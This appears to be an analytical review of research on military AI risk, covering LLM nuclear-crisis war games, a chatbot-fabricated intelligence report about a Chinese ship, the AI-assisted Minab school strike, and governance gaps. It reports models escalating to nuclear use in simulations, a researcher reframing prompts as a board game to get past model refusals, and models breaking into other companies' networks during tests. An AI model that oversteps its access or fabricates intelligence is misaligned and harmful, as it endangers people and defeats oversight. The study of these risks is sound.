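Fujimoto and Benz say that research to anticipate the dangers of AI "critically lags" behind its development and military adoption. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* similarly claims that researchers have understudied the effects of AI on combat systems, military decisions and the norms of war. Neither paper measures the shortfall. A researcher could measure it by listing the AI systems that armies have adopted and finding how long after each system's adoption the first independent study of its failures appeared.

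The two claims are also not fully independent. Fujimoto and Benz say that weapons development is outpacing safety research, and cite 2025 work led by Riley Simmons-Edler, who is also the lead author of *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation*. The claims could both be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations would be.

Some of the missing work has begun to appear. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a technical primer, came out in September 2025, and the scenario exercise followed in October. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) examined AI in the modernisation of NC3 in January 2026. The experiment on automation bias came out in April, and the benchmark and the paper on testing command systems came out in August. These six publications from a 12-month period were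 found without a full search. The claim of a lag is most convincing for tests of systems in use, since none of the six appears to be an independent test of an AI system in a nuclear force.

The shortage of people who understand both AI and nuclear forces may be as serious as the shortage of studies. Participants in the February discussion described a translation problem, in which policymakers often don't know enough about AI models to write precise rules and AI developers often don't know how nuclear forces work. Murphy (2026) makes the same point in *Two Black Boxes*, after a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with nuclear specialists who had come to learn about AI.

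The visit was part of a training programme described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026). The programme runs from March to December 2026. Participants typically have at least seven to ten years' experience in nuclear policy or related fields, and they keep their jobs during the programme. They spend five days with AI engineers, attend monthly online seminars and work in small groups on practical problems such as early warning and crisis communication.

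The institute says this is not a research fellowship. It may produce few papers, so it would barely show up in a bibliometric count. But an official who learns how a model fails could ask a contractor much better questions, and might improve safety more than another article would.

### Nuclear weapons as an analogy for AI

Many publications mention both AI and nuclear weapons without studying AI in nuclear forces. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Hatz searched Scopus, Web of Science, a preprint archive and the web for works in English, and found more through reference lists. Each included work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear field.

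The works fall into four groups. Some cover the early years of nuclear technology, such as the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep research on fission secret. Others borrow strategic ideas. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction, the threat that any nuclear attack would destroy both sides, into a threat to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the world through AI. A large group is about whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The rest cover domestic safety rules, including those for nuclear power stations.

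Critics object that AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the comparison to help. Private companies build most AI, software is easy to copy, and inspectors cannot track it as they track uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still be useful, partly because we can learn from past failures. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. A plan for AI that locked in one country's advantage might fail for the same reason.

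This is a fair defence of the analogy, but these works study how to govern AI, using lessons from nuclear weapons, rather than the use of AI in nuclear forces. A study of Szilárd, for example, cannot show whether AI would mistake sunlight for a missile. Classified by the use they study, most of the 43 publications belong with general research on AI governance. A few, on arms control for military AI, count as military risk and governance research.

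A search for "artificial intelligence" and "nuclear" could return many of these works, which could easily be miscounted as studies of AI in nuclear forces. If a search found 60 real studies of that subject and all 43 analogies, the field would look about 70 per cent larger than it was. The 43 also don't represent research on military AI, because Hatz left out papers that argue for extending existing law or agreements to AI weapons or military decision support, which make up a large part of the legal literature.

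The agendas also mix military and nuclear topics. Lessons from the nuclear age were one of the two themes of the Federation of American Scientists' discussion, and Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear arms control mainly as a model for controlling military AI in general. Only part of each publication covers AI in nuclear forces.

### How medicine sets its priorities

Medicine has more routine ways of deciding what to study. In Britain, the James Lind Alliance brings patients, carers and clinicians together to rank unanswered questions about a disease or treatment, so the people who might suffer from a bad treatment help choose the research. The agendas on military AI come almost entirely from experts and officials. Civilians who live near a battlefield or missile base have had little part in them, though they might well ask different questions.

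Medical researchers have also agreed on what a study of AI must report. In 2020 an international group published SPIRIT-AI, a guideline for planning clinical trials of AI, and CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting them. Researchers who follow CONSORT-AI state which version of the software they used, how they handled poor-quality data, how the software's output contributed to decisions, and the results of any analysis of its errors. The military agendas call for much the same information. For example, a record of the software version would help an army decide whether to run new tests after an update.

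Reporting guidelines do not ensure that anyone runs the trials, and very few of the articles in the MEDLINE study described earlier had tested a model in a real clinical setting. The guidelines make it easier to see what a trial left out, and a journal editor can refuse to publish a report until its authors fill the gaps. No journal editor checks an army's purchase of a warning system, so a purchasing rule or a law would probably have to require a similar checklist.

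## Experiments with language models in simulated nuclear crises

In the best-known research on AI and nuclear war, language models run imaginary countries. In the most widely reported study, from King's College London, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. That result depends a lot on the rules of the game, and it shows little about how governments will use AI. Singer goes further and thinks this research distracts from more likely dangers. He is probably right that machines are unlikely to launch missiles by themselves, but he is too quick to dismiss the danger of machines advising the people who launch them.

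### How the experiments work

A researcher tells a language model that it leads or advises a country, describes a crisis, and gives it a list of actions ranging from talks to nuclear attack. The model picks one. In longer games, a program determines the consequences, adds them to the model's prompt, and has it choose again. The researcher scores the actions by how far they escalate the conflict, then compares the scores across models or sets of instructions.

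Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the first such studies in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. One model played eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, in no predictable pattern. The worst was the only one not trained using human ratings of a model's answers.

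### The King's College study

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. The two fictional states loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that were described in words and ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's cities.

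The rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Threats to destroy cities gained less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear strikes weakened both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not lower a player's score. Some of the seven scenarios pushed the models further toward escalation. One included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack and a statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

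The 95 per cent figure refers to the 20 games, out of 21, in which at least one side took an action at or above "limited nuclear use" on the study's escalation ladder. The exception seems to be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

The paper also reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as that announcement, in 95 per cent of games, and people have confused the two figures. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) applies the number to games in which at least one side signalled, which according to Payne was all of them. AI Frontiers describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", as if this were a share of decisions.

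The share of decisions at or above limited nuclear use was much lower. Payne's tables list only 28 such actions before the last turn of a game. Last turns could add at most 42 more, one for each of the two players in each game. The total is therefore at most 70 of about 650 choices, or 11 per cent. Even this could overstate how often the models fired weapons, because two of the higher steps on the ladder are threats to attack cities. In one game Claude described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

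Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including alerts and threats. For actions at or above limited nuclear use, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of nuclear use in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without one. All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation pushed its actions further up the escalation ladder.

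Payne finds it alarming that no model chose any of the eight options involving concessions. But the models chose 45 times to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which many diplomats would call backing down.

Payne admits that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all the findings and that the scenarios are a small sample of possible crises. The games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Newer versions have already replaced the models, as he expected.

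### Changing the rules and the prompt

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios with no opponent and no way to win. In each scenario, the models recommended one of five actions for a real nuclear-armed state. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nuclear use alone made up less than 2 per cent of every model's answers.

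Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a scenario where only one side had nuclear weapons, a launch always won the game, and the enemy could not retaliate. In the prompt, Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, without mentioning civilians. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Four of the nine models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every version of the test.

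Other models answered differently depending on the language. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then added a sentence to the English prompt telling the model to write out all its analysis in English. The sentence had nothing to do with strategy, but the rate rose to 93 per cent. When the added sentence asked for the analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent.

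Elbaum and Panter tested ways to reduce escalation by a small model from the French company Mistral in a version of Rivera's game. Telling the model, in fewer than 50 extra words, to think about ways to de-escalate cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the score by up to 48 per cent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model is limited evidence for that. The game also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gave in would have scored very well. If a short instruction can make a model calmer, a carelessly written one can probably make it more aggressive.

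| Study | The model's task | What nuclear use achieved | How often models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Play up to 40 turns against another model | It could win territory | In 95% of games, but at most about 11% of choices |
| *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* | Answer a single question | Nothing, as the scenario ended there | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Make the last move of a ten-round game | Certain victory | 0–100% of runs, depending on model, language and position |
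| Elbaum and Panter | Play eight countries for 14 days | The game had no winner | About 0.25% of actions with the standard prompt |

The studies used different models, so the rules may not explain all of the variation. But the rates depend mostly on the rules the researchers chose, so no single rate is a good estimate of the chance that "AI" would use nuclear weapons.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had already found a similar problem when models answered in their own words. This inconsistency is probably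 the most useful finding for a defence ministry, because a model whose recommendation changes when the question is repeated is unreliable whether or not it is aggressive.

### Models compared with people

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared how 214 national security experts and language models simulating their teams responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and the models were bad at imitating different kinds of people. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the results.

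Nobody seems to have published a newer comparison of this kind, and *Benchmark* lists one as future work. Without it, nobody knows whether 95 per cent is high for a game with Payne's rules. Payne calls the models' use of nuclear weapons remarkably high by historical standards, but leaders in real crises could have died in the war, and people playing games are less careful. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites war games in which officers, officials and academics could hack an opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

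Experiments like these can show how a particular model responds to particular instructions, and an agency could use them to reject an unstable model. They cannot establish how states will use AI, because that depends on who consults the model, what data and tools it has, and whether anyone acts on its advice.

### The AI Frontiers critique

A model could start a nuclear war only if a leader had given it the decision beforehand or followed its advice in the crisis. Singer thinks the experiments assume that a government would do one of these, and he considers both extremely unlikely.

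Some of Singer's reasons are technical. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train such a system on, and an enemy could try to fool it with false inputs. But he puts more weight on politics. Leaders tend to be confident in their own judgement, and an elected leader who proposed letting a machine decide would face a public outcry. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. Singer is unimpressed by the Biden–Xi statement on human control because he thinks neither president would ever have considered letting a machine decide.

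He also thinks armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear attacks. In conventional war, AI helps them find and hit moving targets, and American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have already chosen.

Singer would rather have researchers and funders study how AI makes people more likely to go to war, for example through an arms race. Before the First World War, Germany stayed in the naval race although it launched only 59 per cent as many large warships as Britain between 1908 and 1912. Leaders seem to believe a country that far behind in AI would lose everything, so they see each advance by a rival as an emergency.

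Another danger is that governments will misjudge each other's strength, because they can count ships and missiles but can hardly estimate how well a rival's AI would work in battle. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and Singer says these myths contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Fake images made with AI can add to the confusion, and American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to or spread such images.

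The last danger Singer describes is speed. Hypersonic glide weapons use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so they get much closer before anyone detects them. They could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide. He thinks limits on these weapons would do more for peace than rules against machines that launch missiles.

### Advice without delegation

The people who run the simulations mostly agree with Singer about delegation. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and the *Benchmark* team does not support it either. They worry that models will influence the assessments and options that reach leaders.

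Singer answers that leaders will not "blindly follow" advice that contradicts their own judgement. That is probably true, but advice can influence leaders who don't follow it blindly. He points out that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas raised. If a staff officer asks a model for five options and passes on three, the model's output has affected what the president considers, and the president may not know that anyone used a model. The shorter warning times that worry Singer would make such shortcuts more tempting.

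Keeping a human in charge of the launch does not solve this problem. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to it. Erskine and Miller (2026), introducing a journal's special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, are also concerned with existing technology used in such decisions rather than a future machine ruler.

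The extent of AI's use in nuclear command is partly secret. In 2024, Scharre and Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. They revisit that article in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) and find that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They say progress continues, for example in the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. They welcome the Biden–Xi statement as a first step, with much work still to do.

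This supports Singer's view that the Pentagon is in no hurry to automate nuclear decisions. It also supports the reply to him, because a model used for planning or intelligence analysis could affect a crisis long before anyone thinks of the crisis as nuclear. According to Scharre and Depp, the Pentagon has already used AI for both in Iran.

### Threats from an automated system

Singer assumes that leaders have nothing to gain from giving up control, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe a possible gain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation. If a computer will launch automatically, the leader cannot back down as easily, so the threat may become more believable.

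*Delegating Destruction* (2026) reports surveys of people, not experiments with language models. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 British adults in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of the British parliament in October 2024. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They then read an explicit nuclear threat. In one form, people kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch a nuclear weapon if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Each member of the public saw one form, while the politicians saw both in random order.

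In the first survey, participants put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. With automation, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 11 per cent without it.

Respondents to that survey were told explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Respondents to the later two were not, which made those surveys a harder test of the theory. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the evidence from all three as "somewhat inconsistent", so the first survey's results may overstate support for the theory. The public also thought an automated system was more likely to launch by accident, but the politicians did not.

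Participants also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Real governments would rarely be so sure, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt could weaken the effect. Their results show that a leader might have a reason to automate a threat, but not that any leader plans to.

The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system is a partial precedent. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. A person still made the final decision, which fits Singer's argument, but Soviet leaders were willing to automate the steps before it.

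Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build its own Dead Hand. Singer thinks nobody will choose such automation, but they argue for it partly because faster and stealthier weapons leave less time to respond, which is the problem he wants people to study.

Sources disagree about whether Russia has publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz say it has not, while *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* counts it among seven nuclear-armed states that have made such a commitment in some form.

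### Is the attention misplaced?

Nobody seems to have counted studies of AI and nuclear weapons by research question. Singer's "scores" of projects may well include many on warning or advice, and he gives no comparable figure for research on arms races or hypersonic weapons. The press may be more fixated than researchers on machines that launch missiles. Payne writes that his paper is valuable mainly for what it shows about how models reason, but the headlines were about nuclear weapons.

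Some research on automated launch is still worth funding. Singer may be right that governments are very unlikely to automate launch, but nine of them have nuclear weapons, and he would be wrong if even one did so.

None of the crisis simulations includes a person who decides with a model's help, which is a different gap from the one Singer complains about. Researchers could give former officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice, vary how long they have to decide, and see whether their decisions change. Each answer would cost far more than one of the roughly 380,000 responses that *Benchmark* collected from models, because experienced officials are scarce and busy. Testing a few dozen of them would still teach us more about the danger of AI advice than another tournament between chatbots.

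## Reported failures of AI in military use

The simulated crises leave out people who act on a model's advice, but two reported cases from the 2026 war with Iran involved them. In one, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. In the other, American missiles hit a primary school that an outdated record listed as a military site, during a campaign in which AI helped choose the targets. The evidence for the school strike is much stronger, but how much AI contributed to the error is less clear. Most public information about both cases comes from journalists, and the cases are poor evidence of how often military AI fails.

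### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the first report of an incident that spring, which cited four anonymous sources. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes the sequence of events.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). According to its answer, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

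Forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said military planes were already in the air. The military called off the operation after someone checked the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

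Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Schuler credits officials, as does *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst. A safeguard worked, though very late, if officials found the mistake in a routine review, but the military was mostly lucky if the analyst had second thoughts.

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions, and Central Command, which runs US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately answer AFP's. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Four sources make the basic sequence of events fairly credible, but the remark about starting a war is one person's opinion.

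The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but no war followed. Boarding a ship by force during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, but a diplomatic crisis was probably still the most likely result.

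The analyst's second use of AI may have done more harm than the first, because the familiar format of the report apparently made a doubtful claim look like ordinary intelligence. Readers would be more likely to question such a claim in a rough note. CNN also found that different parts of the military use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking the output. Readers may not make up for the lack of a standard, since Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found that people using language models check the results less and less.

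### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts range from 150 to about 180. At least 123 of the dead were children.

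The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not published the results by late October. Most of the detail comes from officials who described its findings to Bloomberg. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), in *五角大楼调查人员*, summarises American reporting on the investigation. US intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

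Central Command used Maven, Palantir's targeting software, in the campaign. Investigators found that some Central Command staff had relied on Maven too much and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI tools helped pick targets and that people approved the strike.

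| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The strike killed at least 150 people | The UN mission's count and several press counts | Well established |
| The missiles were American | The UN mission and US officials speaking to reporters, though Washington had not publicly accepted responsibility by 20 September | Strong |
| An outdated record listed the school as a military site | Officials familiar with the investigation, and dated satellite images | Strong |
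| US forces used AI to help choose targets in Iran | Cooper's public statement | Well established |
| Maven recommended the school as a target | Bloomberg's reporting | Plausible, but no published document confirms it |
| Staff relied on Maven to catch old data | Officials describing an unpublished investigation | Plausible, but no published document confirms it |
| Someone checked what the building was before approving the strike | Cooper's statement covers approval, which is not the same as a check | Unknown |

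Outdated data has also misled military planners who weren't using AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because the databases used to check targets listed the embassy at its former address. So the outdated record on Minab could have led to the same strike even if people had planned the campaign without AI.

AI may have contributed more to the pace of the strikes. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reported that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. But speed is a weak excuse for skipping checks, because spending 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working one eight-hour shift. Planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war, which would have given them longer to check.

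The Pentagon may not have had enough people with the right skills. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field that had withered over two decades. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists staffing cuts among the causes that Bloomberg's sources gave, along with flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. The headline is stronger than these findings because it mentions only AI.

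### The Intercept's argument

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (The Intercept, 28 September 2026), Biddle argued that hardly anyone seemed to care about the ship. He thinks the technology industry, politicians and the press are fixated on whether rogue AI will end humanity, but that few people ask the same question about the Pentagon. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests, and politicians responded by proposing an emergency "kill switch" and a halt to AI development.

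Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, critics of the AI industry, made a similar argument in The Guardian. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarises their article, but its headline misdates the incident by several months.

Three days after CNN's report, and a week before Biddle's article, Targeted News Service carried an announcement that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wanted an investigation. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which covers both the ship and Minab. The senators asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access and to disclose more of their findings to the public. They also asked whether other serious failures of AI targeting had gone undisclosed.

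Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, followed on 29 October by requesting a closed briefing by 11 November. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that they cited the ship and the school as examples of misuse. Their letter was mainly about President Trump's own use of chatbots. According to press reports they cited, he spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and asked how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. If the reports are true, a leader has already consulted a chatbot about a military operation, though they don't show that the answer influenced him.

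A weaker version of Biddle's complaint is easier to defend. All five lawmakers belonged to the minority party, so they could not call hearings or issue subpoenas on their own. The most relevant bill dates from June, before the public knew about the ship (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026). Its sponsors were responding to the Pentagon's treatment of AI companies that set limits on the use of their products. In their letter, the senators also complain that the administration had revoked National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era directive on AI in national security, and that the Pentagon treats governance requirements as obstacles in its AI strategy. The rules they describe were getting looser before CNN's report.

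Biddle's comparison is less fair in two respects. The break-ins by AI models were real events, so the public was not reacting only to speculation. His claim that the ship incident could have led to human extinction is itself quite speculative, because extinction would have required the boarding to start a war with China, the war to become nuclear and the nuclear war to kill everyone.

Content analysis could show whether the ship got less coverage than rogue AI. A researcher could count stories in the same newspapers for two weeks after each disclosure and code how many discuss causes or remedies. If rogue AI did get more coverage, part of the reason could be that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents, which gave reporters and researchers technical accounts to work from, while the Pentagon did not answer questions. It is too early to look for an effect on research, since a study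 begun in late September would probably not be in print by December.

### From two cases to a research gap

A single case can show that a type of failure is possible and how it happens. CNN's report makes it much harder to believe that military reviewers would catch every invented fact.

The two cases suggest that researchers should look beyond autonomous weapons, the best-studied form of military AI, since neither case involved one. An analyst wrote the report on the ship, and people approved the strike on the school, so new rules on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered either case. But two cases are a tiny sample, and both come from one country with an active press. Armies elsewhere may have had worse drone failures that no journalist heard about.

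Outsiders also cannot calculate a failure rate, because they don't know how often the military uses these tools. One error this serious would be alarming if American analysts wrote a thousand reports with AI that spring, but if they wrote a million, their error rate might be lower than that of analysts working without AI.

A failure does not prove a research gap. Researchers had known for years that chatbots invent facts, so the ship incident may show that the military ignored existing research. In Minab, someone had already found the crucial fact in 2019, and more research on targeting ethics would not have connected the two databases. Better evidence of a gap would be a question that investigators needed to answer but could not, such as how often Maven users notice that a record is out of date. The published accounts include no such question, though the unpublished findings might.

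### How medical and military failures become known

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again, so the duty covers some near misses. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too. The FDA publishes the reports in a database that researchers can search.

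The FDA warns that the reports it receives cannot be used to calculate how often a device fails, because many failures go unreported and nobody records every use. Some hospital software does not count as a medical device, so the reporting system does not cover it.

Researchers can sometimes fill these gaps for medical AI because they have access to hospital records. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared its alerts with the records of more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. The Minab case lacks this kind of evidence. The Michigan team knew how many patients had developed sepsis, did not work for the company that made the program, and could publish the result.

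Military failures become public more slowly and less completely than civilian ones. The missile strike on a school in Minab was known at once because it could not be hidden. By 24 March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) had reported on the possible role of AI. The investigators' main findings took almost seven months to reach the press. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the Pentagon had put off a related review. The ship might never have become known outside the government if CNN's sources had not spoken.

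Secrecy explains some of this but probably not all. After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually publishes an investigation report that leaves out protected material. It could do the same after a failure of intelligence software, at least when the enemy would learn little from the report.

Investigators could also use chat logs, if someone keeps them. Raskin and Garcia argue that the president's exchanges with chatbots are official records that the law requires him to preserve. The National Archives advises agencies to keep AI material that officials rely on in decisions, but Wilkinson notes that each agency judges for itself when that applies.

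The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI, relies largely on the press. It groups news reports by incident, so counting reports instead of incidents would give a famous case far more weight than an obscure one. Some reports are also about something other than malfunctions. Judging by its headline, The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) is about whose AI the military used.

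Counting the military incidents would also require a researcher to read the database's incidents one by one and record who was using the AI. One of the database's coding schemes is the MIT list of risks, whose weapons category would include incidents involving cybercriminals as well as armies. An editor could also reasonably file Minab under unreliable performance, along with the sepsis program.

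## Whether an imbalance weakens risk governance

Even solid proof that researchers neglect military AI would not show that the rules for it are worse as a result. That conclusion takes an argument with four premises:

1. Military AI carries a larger share of the serious risk from AI than its share of risk research.
2. Good rules depend on research that is independent and public.
3. Findings from civilian AI do not transfer well enough to make up the difference.
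4. More open research would reach the people who decide.

The argument needs all four. If civilian findings transfer well, for example, a shortage of military studies does little harm, however large it is.

### Shares of risk and of research

Maas and colleagues give a good reason to think military AI deserves a large share of risk research. All AI systems can fail in unexpected ways, but many armed forces adopting AI still lack clear safety standards for buying or developing it, and some failures could happen near nuclear weapons. Ruhl (2022) called AI-enabled warfare "under-studied and under-funded" in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, the Founders Pledge report that recommended more funding.

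Some of this has changed since 2022. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, refers to a "growing number of studies and reports" on whether AI in nuclear forces could make war more likely. Erskine and Miller think scholars and policymakers now mostly study AI that helps armies fight and pay much less attention to AI that could influence a government's decision to start a war.

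The main objection is that medical and financial AI affect far more people than military AI does. Hospitals and banks can use AI on hundreds of millions of people, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put both finance and national security among the most vulnerable sectors.

Invented numbers show how hard this is to settle. If doctors used AI to treat 500 million patients a year and its errors killed one in 100,000 of them, 5,000 people would die each year. Military AI would match this toll on average if it added a one-in-20,000 chance each year of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people. Nobody knows whether the real chance is above or below that. The premise is easier to defend if "serious risk" covers only catastrophes, but then the argument no longer applies to most of the harm that AI rules try to prevent.

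The risk probably also varies within military AI. Horowitz concludes that nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident that they could retaliate after an attack. If he is right, researchers should pay more attention to states with small or vulnerable arsenals. More papers on American missile submarines would narrow the overall gap in research attention but do little about the danger from those states.

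### Independent public research

Deeks (2025) argues in *The Double Black Box* that leaving oversight to insiders is a problem because agencies that make decisions in secret are adopting AI that their own staff may not understand. In a Just Security article of the same title, she writes that Congress lacks the staff and expertise to oversee these agencies well, and that courts mostly defer to the executive. Secrecy can also make officials careless and prone to groupthink, which people with other views and goals can help correct.

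The United States spent billions of dollars on secret projects such as a nuclear-powered aircraft and an X-ray laser. In *Removing Knowledge* (2004), the historian of science Peter Galison argues that these projects rested on bad scientific assumptions and could not have survived open international review.

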